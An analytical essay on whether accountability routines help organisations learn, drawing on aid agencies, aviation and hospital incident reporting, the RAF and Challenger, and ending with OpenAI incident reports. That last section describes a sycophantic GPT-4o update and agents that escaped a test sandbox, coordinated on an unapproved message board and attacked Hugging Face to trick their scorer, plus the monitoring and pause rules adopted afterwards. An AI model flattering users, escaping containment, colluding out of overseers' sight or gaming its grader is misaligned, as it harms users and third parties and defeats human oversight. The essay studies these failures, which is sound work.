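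Vähämäki and colleagues ask whether agencies could report less and put the resources saved into planning. They want to rethink results-based management rather than abandon it. They acknowledge that research so far covers few organisations or few interviews in each.

Their finding supports the critics' view that compulsory reports teach people little. But donors often require the planning exercise too, so a compulsory routine can apparently start a useful argument if it comes before a decision. This matches the laboratory finding that accountability works better when people expect it before they have made up their minds.

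This evidence alone is a risky basis for cutting reporting. Planners use evaluations of earlier projects, and those evaluations need data. A donor that stopped counting working pumps might save money this year but plan the next project with less information. Reports may also deter fraud or neglect, which staff who find them boring might not notice. A sensible first step would be to stop collecting figures that nobody has used for a decision in several years.

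### Why staff might blame the reports

Interviewees have their own reasons to dislike reporting, which takes up their time and gives other people material to criticise them with. A project officer who chose the wrong pump may also find it more comfortable to blame the logframe for preventing her from adapting, and she could sincerely believe this even if it were untrue.

Evaluators also have an interest in the answer, because their profession depends on the belief that evaluation can serve both accountability and learning. Picciotto quotes a former head of the World Bank's evaluation group who said that in 20 years as an evaluator she had never had difficulty reconciling the two.

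Interviewees' admissions are more convincing than their complaints. GIZ and KfW staff probably aren't inventing their claim that they filter information, because it makes them look bad. Their explanation that the ministry's demands made them do it is less reliable, because it shifts the blame. In the German study, staff who were used to managing the ministry's impressions may also have done so with the two visiting researchers, despite being promised confidentiality.

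Similar answers don't prove that an explanation is right either. Esser and Janus were surprised by how closely the examples from the two organisations matched, sometimes down to the wording, and their last three interviews produced no new themes. The interviewees may have had the same experience of the same ministry or may have been repeating an explanation popular in their profession, and more interviews of the same kind couldn't distinguish between the two.

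Most people in these agencies also have no experience of doing the same job without results reporting, so they can only guess what they would have learned without it. Researchers could get better evidence by tracing particular failures through the files. For a failure such as broken pumps, they could record when the field office first mentioned it, when head office found out and when the plan changed, and then compare agencies with strict and loose reporting rules.

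## Surveys and case studies in hospitals, aviation and spaceflight

Airlines and hospitals have asked staff for decades to report errors and near-misses, so they often have a record of who first noticed a failure, which aid agencies seldom keep. Their records and surveys show more clearly whether people report problems, what happens to the reports, and whether practice changes.

### Why American pilots report to NASA

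In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way of warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such events. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so it soon handed the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

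Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. They give their names so that NASA's analysts can phone them with questions. The analysts then remove the identifying details, date-stamp the part of the form with the name on it and send that part back. If a report describes a fixable hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, the analysts alert the FAA or the airport, but they can't order anyone to act.

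FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the event in another way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a person who reported the event within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently, and has no other violation on record from the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence.

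The Aviation Safety Reporting System is a fixed routine, and its fixed rules probably encourage pilots to report. Pilots can read the FAA's conditions for waiving penalties beforehand and keep the stamped strip as proof that they filed a report. A manager's informal promise not to punish anyone gives less assurance, because she can change her mind.

The waiver also affects what people report. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude knows that the controller may have seen it on radar, so he has a good reason to file. A pilot who nearly makes a mistake that nobody else could have noticed does not need the waiver's protection. ASRS therefore probably receives a larger share of the violations that others might detect than of the near-mistakes that only the pilot noticed.

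ASRS reports can show that a hazard exists and how it looked from the cockpit. If 300 reports describe a certain mistake, it happened roughly 300 times or more, allowing for duplicates and false reports. But the reports can't show how common the mistake is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. NASA does not verify most reports, and because it removes the names, researchers can't check whether a pilot who wrote down a lesson flew differently afterwards. This limits what Morris and Moore could conclude from the ASRS reports they used.

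Britain relies more on mandatory reporting, which is hard to enforce when only the staff know what happened. Paylor (2007) describes a system with several layers, topped by a mandatory scheme for reporting to the regulator that had developed over 30 years. Most of those involved thought that it worked well, but *Investigating Reporting Culture*, an interview study of British pilots, began partly because the regulator and the pilots' union both suspected that some kinds of event went unreported.

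The European Union's aviation regulator told the Flight Safety Foundation that trust and expected consequences influence reporting more than the existence of a reporting channel does. In the same article, Cortés warns that an organisation quickly destroys trust if it encourages reports before it can act on them.

### What nurses fear, and what they don't know

Hospitals have copied much of this from aviation, with mixed results. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, Smit and Peddle (2025) reviewed 16 studies, published from 2019 to 2024, with a total of 3,782 nurses. The recurring theme was fear. Nurses feared discipline, demotion, financial penalties, legal action, and losing their jobs or their colleagues' respect. In one study, 68% of respondents said their hospital had a blame culture. In another, 71% of the nurses who had experienced an adverse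 event had not reported it.

These figures support the critics, but nurses also had reasons other than fear for not reporting. In an Ethiopian study, 43% of nurses did not know where to find the form or how to submit it, and in an Italian one, only 40% knew that an online system existed. Many nurses regarded near-misses as a routine part of the job and did not think they needed reporting. Such nurses might not report even in a hospital that never punished anyone.

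Reports of blame also vary between studies. In one, 53% of nurses said coworkers blamed them after an error, while in another only about a quarter said colleagues blamed the person responsible.

Half of the 16 studies come from Iran, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and none comes from Britain or the United States, so the percentages may not apply there. In nearly all the surveys, nurses answered only once. Smit and Peddle don't compare strict hospitals with lenient ones. Nurses who didn't report may also say they were afraid because it sounds better than admitting they didn't bother. The review is good evidence that many nurses are afraid, but weaker evidence that fear explains most of the missing reports.

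*Incident reporting systems* (Hewitt, Chreim and Forster, 2016) cites a Canadian study that searched patients' charts for incidents in adult medicine and surgery and found that staff had reported only 15% of them. Searching charts gives the kind of independent count that the earlier reporting model needs, although it also misses errors that nobody wrote down.

### Just culture in a radiotherapy service

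Many organisations have tried to reduce this fear with a just culture policy. Dekker, in *Just Culture*, notes that some people suspect such a policy lets staff escape accountability. In practice, somebody has to decide which errors were honest. Under British military aviation's manual, *MAS Issue 10*, investigators use a flowchart to classify the person's behaviour, then determine how far the person is accountable and what to do about it.

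A flowchart makes decisions more consistent, but people still have to use judgement. If a mechanic deliberately breaks a rule by skipping a check that everyone on her shift has skipped for years, punishing her would do little about the reason they all skip it. The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether a comparable colleague would have done the same in her place. If so, the fault probably lies in how the organisation arranges the work.

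Two surveys of radiotherapy staff in Sydney show how employees can experience such a policy. Adamson, Beldham-Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating incident learning systems and safety culture in two radiation oncology departments*, questioned 94 people in two health districts. When asked about obstacles to reporting, 31% said that it took too long, 22% didn't know how to use or understand the system, and 18% feared negative action. Some complained that reports disappeared without feedback.

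One district then replaced its paper forms with an electronic system. A trained team reviewed every report within 24 hours, staff discussed the reports at monthly meetings, and a full-time safety officer kept the system going. Crouch, Adamson and colleagues repeated the survey in 2021 and compared the answers with that district's earlier ones (*Learning in radiation oncology*, 2024).

| | 2019 (70 people) | 2021 (65 people) |
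|---|---|---|
| Department has a no-blame culture | 83% | 92% |
| Has received or seen negative action over a report | 20% | 23% |
| Reporting takes too long | 31% | 35% |
| Department has shown that it can learn from reports | 24% | 46% |
| Reports per 1,000 courses of treatment | 134 | 164 |

The first two rows show that belief in a no-blame culture rose, but so did the share of people who said they had met with blame. The second increase amounts to about one person, from 14 of 70 (20%) to about 15 of 65 (23%), so it doesn't show that blame increased. The surveys may also have been unable to show a recent improvement, because the earlier questionnaire asked whether staff had *ever* received or seen negative action. If the later one kept that wording, a reprimand from ten years before would count in both surveys, and the share could hardly fall unless people left.

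The rise from 83% to 92% is not much more reliable, since it is a difference between about 58 people and 60. In the original survey of both districts, 69% of staff said yes to a no-blame culture, 17% said no, and 14% gave another answer. The 83% reported later may therefore include everyone who did not say no. Crouch and colleagues also added "sometimes" as an answer to several questions, and far more of the medical physicists, who had been the most doubtful group, took part in the second survey.

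Differences in what was counted also explain some of the increase in reporting. The share of staff who had filed a report rose from 49% to 71%, but the first figure, from Adamson and colleagues, covers six months and the second covers twelve. The new system also invited reports of minor breaches of procedure, which staff had not always counted before.

The most encouraging result is that nearly twice the share of staff thought the department had shown it could learn, but this is still an opinion. Boskeljon-Horst writes that there is little evidence that safety culture assessments predict accidents, and cites a case in which the assessment gave the wrong indication. Crouch and colleagues also mention changes in protocols and training, which are closer to learning in the sense used here.

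The new system was still fairly strict, with set categories, compulsory training and a 24-hour deadline, and the legal duty to report large dose errors remained in force. If it improved learning, it did so mainly by making sure that somebody read the reports and replied.

### England gives up its fixed triggers

The English National Health Service (NHS) has changed its rules on a much larger scale. Under its Serious Incident Framework, last revised in 2015, an incident that met a defined threshold of harm required an investigation, usually a root cause analysis. The hospital normally had 60 working days to send its report to the body that paid for the care.

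Louch, Macrae and colleagues (2025), in *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, reviewed 19 studies of this period. In a survey of 581 clinicians at 11 NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals and other services), some felt that staff completed reports to meet targets rather than to improve care. In another survey, of 267 staff, a third had never reported an incident. Among those who had, only 28% said they had received feedback, and 60% had noticed similar incidents happening again.

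The old framework's results varied from place to place. Ambulance staff told researchers that a strong blame culture had weakened over the years. At one trust, the records of 133 incidents involving CT scans mentioned no disciplinary action and typically recommended support and training. An endoscopy department sorted 73 incidents into levels, so that only six received a full root cause analysis and a senior colleague reviewed 53. Local staff could apparently make the national routine much less rigid.

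In August 2022 NHS England published the replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), and most trusts adopted it over the next year or two. It has no general threshold for a "serious" incident. Each trust studies its own record, writes a plan, and decides which incidents it is likely to learn something new from. If patients keep falling on one ward and the causes are already clear, the trust can work on preventing falls instead of investigating the next one. Staff can also hold a short team discussion or review many similar cases instead of carrying out a full investigation.

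PSIRF still has some fixed requirements. A death that was probably due to problems in care requires a full investigation, as do certain events that should never happen, such as an operation on the wrong part of the body. The local plan needs approval from outside the trust. PSIRF also does not change the courts or the professional regulators, so nurses have much the same reason as before to fear losing their registration. The reform is therefore a better test of the effects of fixed triggers and deadlines than of the effects of sanctions.

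There is still little evidence about PSIRF's results. Louch and colleagues belong to the Response Study, a research programme that is evaluating PSIRF as trusts put it into practice, and their review mainly provides a baseline. The effect will be difficult to measure because, apart from some early adopters, trusts changed at about the same time, which leaves few to compare them with. The NHS was also replacing its national database of incidents in those years, so a jump in the number of reports could come from the new software. Trusts are also meant to carry out fewer investigations under PSIRF, so a fall in their number could mean that staff are thinking harder about a few cases, or that managers are using the framework to justify looking at fewer.

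Research from elsewhere suggests that looser triggers may not solve the hardest problem, which is getting organisations to make effective changes. In *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues (2025) questioned health staff in Australia, most of them involved in incident reviews, and a few international experts. Of the 99 who completed the survey, 95% thought the reviews valuable for safety, but only 68% agreed that they help to prevent a repeat, and 58% that organisations consistently accept the recommendations. Reviewers described a learned powerlessness, in which they expected managers to reject expensive changes to the system and so recommended cheaper, weaker ones.

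They also said that hospitals varied in whether anyone checked that a recommendation had been carried out. The defenders of accountability have a good case here, because a hospital may have to answer in detail for completing its review by the deadline without having to answer to anyone for whether the ward is safer a year later.

### Two learning systems in the Royal Air Force

Baxter, Colledge and Turner (2017), in *A study of accountability in two organizational learning frameworks*, compared two learning systems inside the Royal Air Force (RAF) and found that accountability to superiors helped people learn in one but hindered them in the other. Because both systems belonged to the same strict hierarchy, the study avoided some of the problem of comparing separate organisations, which may learn differently for many other reasons.

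Their research used the repertory grid, an interview method in which people compare several familiar things, often three at a time, and say how two are alike and different from the third. It brings out the distinctions people make themselves, which is useful in an organisation where everyone knows the official answer.

Where accountability helped, it made people more likely to report problems quickly and accurately and to take follow-up action, but where it did harm, people tended to avoid reporting bad news to escape punishment and protect their reputations. Baxter and colleagues identify two differences: in the successful system, the aims of learning agreed with what superiors otherwise held people to account for, and reporting a failure improved a person's reputation. Without both conditions, the same hierarchy discouraged reports.

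An invented example shows how this could happen to one person. A corporal finds a chafed fuel pipe and reports it. Her squadron answers for the safety of its aircraft, so her commander is pleased, and her annual appraisal praises her vigilance. A month later she sees that her unit's new way of planning exercises wastes two days each time. Her commander introduced that method and answers for its success. Her rank and commander are the same as before, and the form is probably similar, but an equally honest report would now count against the commander, who writes her appraisal.

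Both systems held people accountable to superiors, but only one failed, which is a problem for both sides of the debate. Such accountability can't by itself explain the failure, but it also doesn't work automatically, as some defenders imply it does. The outcome seems to depend on whether reporting a failure counts for or against the person who reports it. The ASRS waiver is consistent with this, since it gives pilots some protection when they file a report.

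However, the argument is close to circular. Baxter and colleagues conclude that accountability to hierarchy is negative only when it conflicts with the learning objectives, but researchers could easily diagnose such a conflict wherever learning had failed. A fair test would first examine appraisal forms and promotion decisions, then use them to predict which units will report more. With only two systems, other differences between them could also explain the result.

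The RAF had a strong reason to put effort into rewarding reports. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Wilson (2023) recounts in *The challenges of an Air Safety culture and delivering air power* that the government appointed the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to review the loss and its wider background. His 2009 report severely criticised the aircraft's safety case, the document meant to show that it was safe to fly. People had completed this required routine without really looking for danger. The writers had left many hazards open, and Haddon-Cave thought that the widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the exercise.

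Brailsford (2011), the RAF's inspector of flight safety, said in a presentation on just culture that error reports had tripled in a year, though he still wanted more near-misses reported. The increase is more likely to reflect greater willingness to report than three times as many errors. Whitehead, Jun and Waterson (2017), in *Tough Love*, studied the years after the Haddon-Cave inquiry and found that leadership, training and stronger regulation had helped, while fear of litigation, a "can-do" attitude and habitual rule-breaking had hindered progress. They also warn that more safety bureaucracy may create an illusion of safety, which would repeat the fault that Haddon-Cave found.

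A Canadian hospital provides a close parallel to the RAF case. Hewitt and colleagues interviewed 85 people in two divisions that used the same electronic reporting system. In general medicine, most reports came from nurses and concerned falls and medication errors that had already happened. One manager usually investigated alone, staff got little feedback, and it was hard to trace any improvement to a report. In obstetrics and newborn care, people also reported near-misses and poor communication. A team from several professions investigated, and staff could see which changes came from which reports.

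Both divisions used the same software, so it can't explain the difference. Hewitt and colleagues point to litigation, joint training across professions, and whether the system was introduced top-down, as in one division, or bottom-up, as in the other. Past punishments may also have mattered. A senior nurse in general medicine had grown up believing that three medication errors led to discipline, though she wasn't sure this had ever been true.

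Fixed routines can make criticism a habit. Ron, Lipshitz and Popper, in *How Organizations Learn*, studied the reviews that an Israeli F-16 squadron held after its flights. Pilots used the reviews to find and correct errors, but they also compared themselves with one another and felt the group's control. They were accountable mostly to colleagues who flew the same aircraft and could make the same mistakes. The study had no comparison squadron without reviews, so it can't show how much the reviews contributed to learning.

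### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Engineers had reported a fault in the space shuttle many times before that fault destroyed Challenger in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Their superiors had read the reports, discussed them at formal reviews, and approved the flights.

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers assumed that the gas would not damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that the gas had eroded one. They investigated, concluded that the joint had a sufficient margin of safety, and recommended flying again. More damage followed on later flights, some of it worse, and each time the engineers widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

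In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a recurring sequence that she calls the normalisation of deviance. A sign of danger appeared, engineers formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the flight became evidence that the risk had been acceptable, and the next decision started from that conclusion.

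Vaughan came to believe that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. Before each launch, a flight readiness review passed through four levels, from the contractor to NASA's senior managers. Reviewers at each level asked critical questions, and engineers had to defend their conclusions with data. In her account, this procedure turned a worrying surprise into an approved and documented risk, and each higher level received a shorter summary with less of the original doubt.

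Some at NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because a ring had eroded by only a third of the depth at which it would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, answered that the ring was not supposed to erode at all. The damage showed that the engineers did not understand the joint, so they had no basis for calculating a safety factor.

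The night before the Challenger launch, the forecast was unusually cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would seal the booster joints too slowly. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged them in a teleconference. The engineers had seen bad damage after the flight at 53°F, but also some after a flight at 75°F, and could not prove that cold was the cause. Thiokol's managers conferred among themselves and withdrew the recommendation.

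Vaughan thinks even this meeting largely followed NASA's culture, in which a sound engineering argument needed numbers. The engineers had something closer to Honig's soft information, a trained sense of danger that they could not put in a form others would accept. On this reading, the routine failed because people applied its standard of evidence to a case where the evidence was incomplete.

### Was it the schedule?

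The presidential commission put more weight on pressure. NASA had promised far more flights than it could manage. It flew nine times in 1985 and was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, but it had too few spare parts and too little time to train crews. NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch several times. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their minds, against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer".

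If pressure was the main cause, we would expect standards to have slipped as the schedule tightened, and managers to have known they were taking an unusual risk. If Vaughan is right, we would expect people to have started accepting the risk early, accepted more of it gradually, and sincerely believed it was acceptable.

The early history fits Vaughan's account better. Engineers accepted the first O-ring erosion in 1981, after only two shuttle flights, and those who knew the joint best recommended flying again. NASA also postponed other launches for technical reasons. Vaughan points out that a manager concerned only with the schedule would have seen that losing a shuttle would cause a far longer delay than waiting for a warmer afternoon.

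The evening before the launch fits the pressure account better. Thiokol's engineers later testified that managers normally made them prove that a launch was safe, but this time made them prove that it was unsafe, which was a departure from the routine. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, and an executive in Utah signed it instead. The managers who ran the teleconference did not tell the most senior launch officials about the engineers' objection. Vaughan says the rules did not require them to, but following the rules so narrowly was convenient for people who wanted to launch.

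The explanations can also work together. Years of approved erosion had made the engineers' fears sound like an old worry that NASA had already dealt with, and the late schedule gave managers a reason not to reopen it. Pressure may also have affected the earlier reviews without leaving a trace in the files, since redesigning the joint would have stopped the programme for a long time. Investigators of the 2003 Columbia disaster again found both a long-accepted fault, foam breaking off the fuel tank, and a demanding schedule. Columbia shows that the combination persisted, but it does little to separate the effects of the two causes.

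Whichever account is right, Challenger counts against a simple version of the defenders' claim. The reviews did force people to attend to the O-rings, repeatedly and in writing. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of them, but a manager then waived it before every flight. A constraint that one person can routinely waive may be worse than none, because it leaves a record suggesting that somebody has dealt with the danger.

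### Why disasters are a poor sample

Thiokol's engineers might have won the argument against launching Challenger if they had charted every earlier flight. In the teleconference they compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The link appeared when the commission later added the undamaged flights. O-rings had been damaged on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or warmer and on all four launches at 63°F or colder.

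Studying review routines only through disasters risks the same mistake. In an invented example, 1,000 projects pass through strict safety reviews and ten end in disaster. Investigators find that in all ten, reviewers had gradually come to accept a warning sign. If reviewers had also done so in 396 of the other 990 projects, then 10 of the 406 projects with an accepted warning would have failed, about 2.5%, and none of the rest, so accepting warnings would look dangerous. But if reviewers had accepted a warning in all 990, accepting one would not distinguish the failures from the successes. The ten investigations would have the same findings in both cases.

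The second possibility is plausible. Complicated machines rarely behave exactly as designed, and engineers who stopped for every anomaly would never fly. NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters. Reviewers accepted many anomalies on the other 133 flights, and most did no harm. After an accident, investigators know which anomaly mattered and can trace it back through the files to find each missed opportunity, but the reviewers saw it on a list with many others.

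Studies of disasters also leave out the cases in which the routine worked. When a readiness review delays a launch and engineers replace a cracked part, nobody investigates or writes a book about it. NASA's reviews could have prevented no accidents or dozens, and the history of Challenger is consistent with either. That history can show in detail how a routine can fail even when people follow it, but not how often this happens or whether a looser arrangement would have done better.

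Reports of near-misses should fill some of this gap, because they come from days that ended well. They become more important as an industry gets safer and has fewer accidents to study. But *"Free lessons" in aviation safety* (2004) points out that this same success can lead people to play down how bad an incident could have been, and so to learn less from it. Voluntary reports also leave out the flights on which nobody saw anything worth mentioning. To find out how often reviews fail, researchers would have to draw a random sample of accepted warnings, including those that came to nothing, and have engineers judge each decision without knowing the outcome.

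## Incident reports from AI developers

The commission that investigated Challenger could call witnesses and read NASA's files. When an AI model misbehaves, the public usually hears about it from the model's developer, which also decides what to investigate and how much to publish. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published detailed accounts of two such failures, one in 2025 and one in 2026. In both cases, some of its staff noticed something odd before anyone outside the company did.

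### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. A week later OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how the update had passed its checks.

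OpenAI tested every candidate model in several ways. Staff ran it on sets of questions that measured its personality and skills such as maths and coding. In-house experts also talked to it, which they called a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to stop a launch. Finally, it gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings, preferences and habits.

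The update did well on the question sets and in the A/B test. Some of the experts said that the model felt slightly off, but they were thinking more of its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether a few experts' impressions justified holding back an update that users liked, and it released the update.

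By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its flattery of users, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This case doesn't seem to fit the critics' usual story, because OpenAI's account mentions nobody who kept quiet for fear of a penalty and no plan that obliged managers to launch. They were free to wait. The case is closer to the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers couldn't put their worries into numbers. OpenAI's testers reported a problem, if vaguely, but the company failed to draw the right lesson from their report. It changed its practice within days of releasing the model to users.

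The numbers that outweighed the testers were also misleading. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then relied on the same kind of rating in the A/B test. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 10 in every 100 updates are too flattering, and that 90% of those do well in an A/B test, compared with 60% of the others. Then 63 updates do well and 9 of them are too flattering, so a good result raises the chance that an update is too flattering from 10% to 14%.

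Testing the changes one at a time may also have hidden the fault. OpenAI's early view was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together made the model more prone to flattery.

OpenAI doesn't say how often the testers' earlier doubts had turned out to be unfounded, so the decision to overrule them may look worse in hindsight than it was. If experts find something slightly off in most updates, overruling them will usually be right.

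### Did OpenAI correct the routine or enlarge it?

OpenAI promised, among other things, to add a sycophancy test to its launch checks. This sensible single-loop fix enlarges the routine and should catch the same fault next time, but it won't catch an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI's second promise went further: it would treat behavioural problems, such as those with deception, reliability or personality, as formal grounds for blocking a launch. If necessary, it would do so based on expert judgement, even when A/B test results were good. This changes what the company accepts as evidence, so the promise as stated is a fair example of double-loop learning.

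However, OpenAI didn't say whose judgement would be enough to block an update, or how many testers would have to object. Without such a rule, the same managers might weigh vague doubts against encouraging figures as before, only with a reminder to take the doubts seriously. Giving every tester a veto would be too strict, since almost any update will bother somebody.

OpenAI made these promises within days of the rollback, so its account can't show whether it kept them. Good evidence that it had would be a later decision to stop a launch because testers disliked a model that users had rated highly. OpenAI did delay a model called Astra in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. But by then its models had attacked another company and it was under heavy public pressure, so the delay is weak evidence of how much weight it gives to testers'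 doubts.

That attack also exposed a limit of the 2025 reform, which applied to launches. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, so no launch review would have examined it. OpenAI has since said it will test behaviour throughout a model's life, including in models it uses only internally, which enlarges the routine again.

### Six weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack

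In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet, but OpenAI had switched off some other safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents got out of the environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test was meant to help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needed before release, so in this case part of the safety routine caused the harm.

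OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, shows that its staff had noticed signs of trouble several times.

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident were not aware of the message board |
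| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that a shared internal service had been taken over at administrator level | They took the service offline, closed the known hole and told the software's maker. Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
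| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | Responders found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed.

Some people at OpenAI already had the information that its leaders lacked on 5 July. At least one team had seen the message board in late May. The June responders may also have known about it. OpenAI writes that they linked the activity to an evaluation in which agents were using the board, but it may have added the detail about the board with hindsight. What these staff knew did not reach the people who had to decide whether the tests could restart.

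The June alert is a different kind of failure, because the right people did look at the evidence. OpenAI reports that they advised letting the evaluation continue, but does not say why. One plausible reason is that a test of hacking skills produces activity that looks like hacking, so responders may consider an alarm explained once they trace it to such a test.

On 5 July the responders worked quickly and fixed a real vulnerability. But they treated the event as a security fault, so they asked how the agents had got in and how to keep them out. They could also have asked why the agents kept trying to break out, and whether the evaluation should run in that form. The difference between these two sets of questions resembles Argyris's distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that nobody had yet understood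 the wider implications of the message board and the internet access. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the board, which may have made the problem look solved.

Critics of rigid routines can find some support in OpenAI's statement that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety incident and security incident. Fixed categories can send a problem to people who see only part of it. But the published account points much more to unshared knowledge and misjudged alerts than to rigid gates. The June responders were not following a rule that required them to continue, and no plan prevented OpenAI from keeping the evaluations closed after 5 July.

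OpenAI also had formal channels. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), which covers AI safety concerns and retaliation, the company asks staff to report early even if they are unsure. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out steps for triaging, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. A written policy doesn't prove that people felt safe to use it, but the May team and the June responders seem to have had little personal reason to hide what they saw, because the agents, not the staff, had misbehaved. A just culture policy would probably not have helped much.

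Better learning may not have been the only way to prevent the attack. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, write that many security experts think basic controls could have stopped many of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told them that the company had lacked sufficient controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. On the experts' view, isolating the network properly years earlier could have prevented the attack even if nobody at OpenAI understood the agents' behaviour in June.

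Almost everything known about these warnings comes from OpenAI itself. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its shorter public summary, published the same day in August, it wrote that they "should have". It also said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response, which matter most for organisational learning.

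### Who could stop the evaluation

OpenAI's planned remedies would mostly make its routine more rigid. It is writing rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. It already has a fixed rule for the most severe alerts, under which responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

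This reverses the burden of proof. Before Challenger, Thiokol's engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, and in June 2026 the evaluation went on because responders saw no need to stop it. Now doubt is supposed to be enough reason to pause. This makes sense if pausing does little harm. Suppose a needless pause loses one day of testing and a missed break-out is as bad as losing 500 days. Then pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real break-out is above 1 in 500, and a responder who waits until she is fairly sure will wait far too long.

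But the rule might not have changed anything on 27 June. It would have applied only if the alert counted as severe, and the responders could have argued that they had found an innocent source for the activity within half an hour. The rule also gives tired staff an incentive to dismiss an alert as a false alarm just before the half hour is up. If nearly all alerts are harmless, this may become a habit, much as a NASA manager waived the launch constraint before every flight. OpenAI is working on a stricter backup that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert.

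OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, which had not covered the July evaluations. When it replayed the July activity through the new system, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. However, OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the replay is weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

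A real event in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. This is a large change from practice in June. But it is a single success reported by the company itself, and nobody outside the company can tell how many similar events the monitors missed.

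### The terms of the independent inquiry

OpenAI asked two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their report and its terms.

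The investigators, who took no payment, spoke to OpenAI's staff and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents mostly attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. A common account was that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but they had already worked out how to produce those. A developer that believed this account might have protected the wrong thing, so outside access seems to have improved the diagnosis.

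But the inquiry covered only the agents, and almost only the week from 7 to 13 July, which began on the day the evaluations resumed. The observation in May, the alert in June and the decision to restart the tests all came earlier. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. We can therefore learn a good deal from their work about what the agents did, but hardly anything about why the company failed to act sooner.

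Greenblatt acknowledges these limits and calls OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out the narrow window. She adds that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company had given the agents and was noticeably less technical than the one Hugging Face had published a month earlier.

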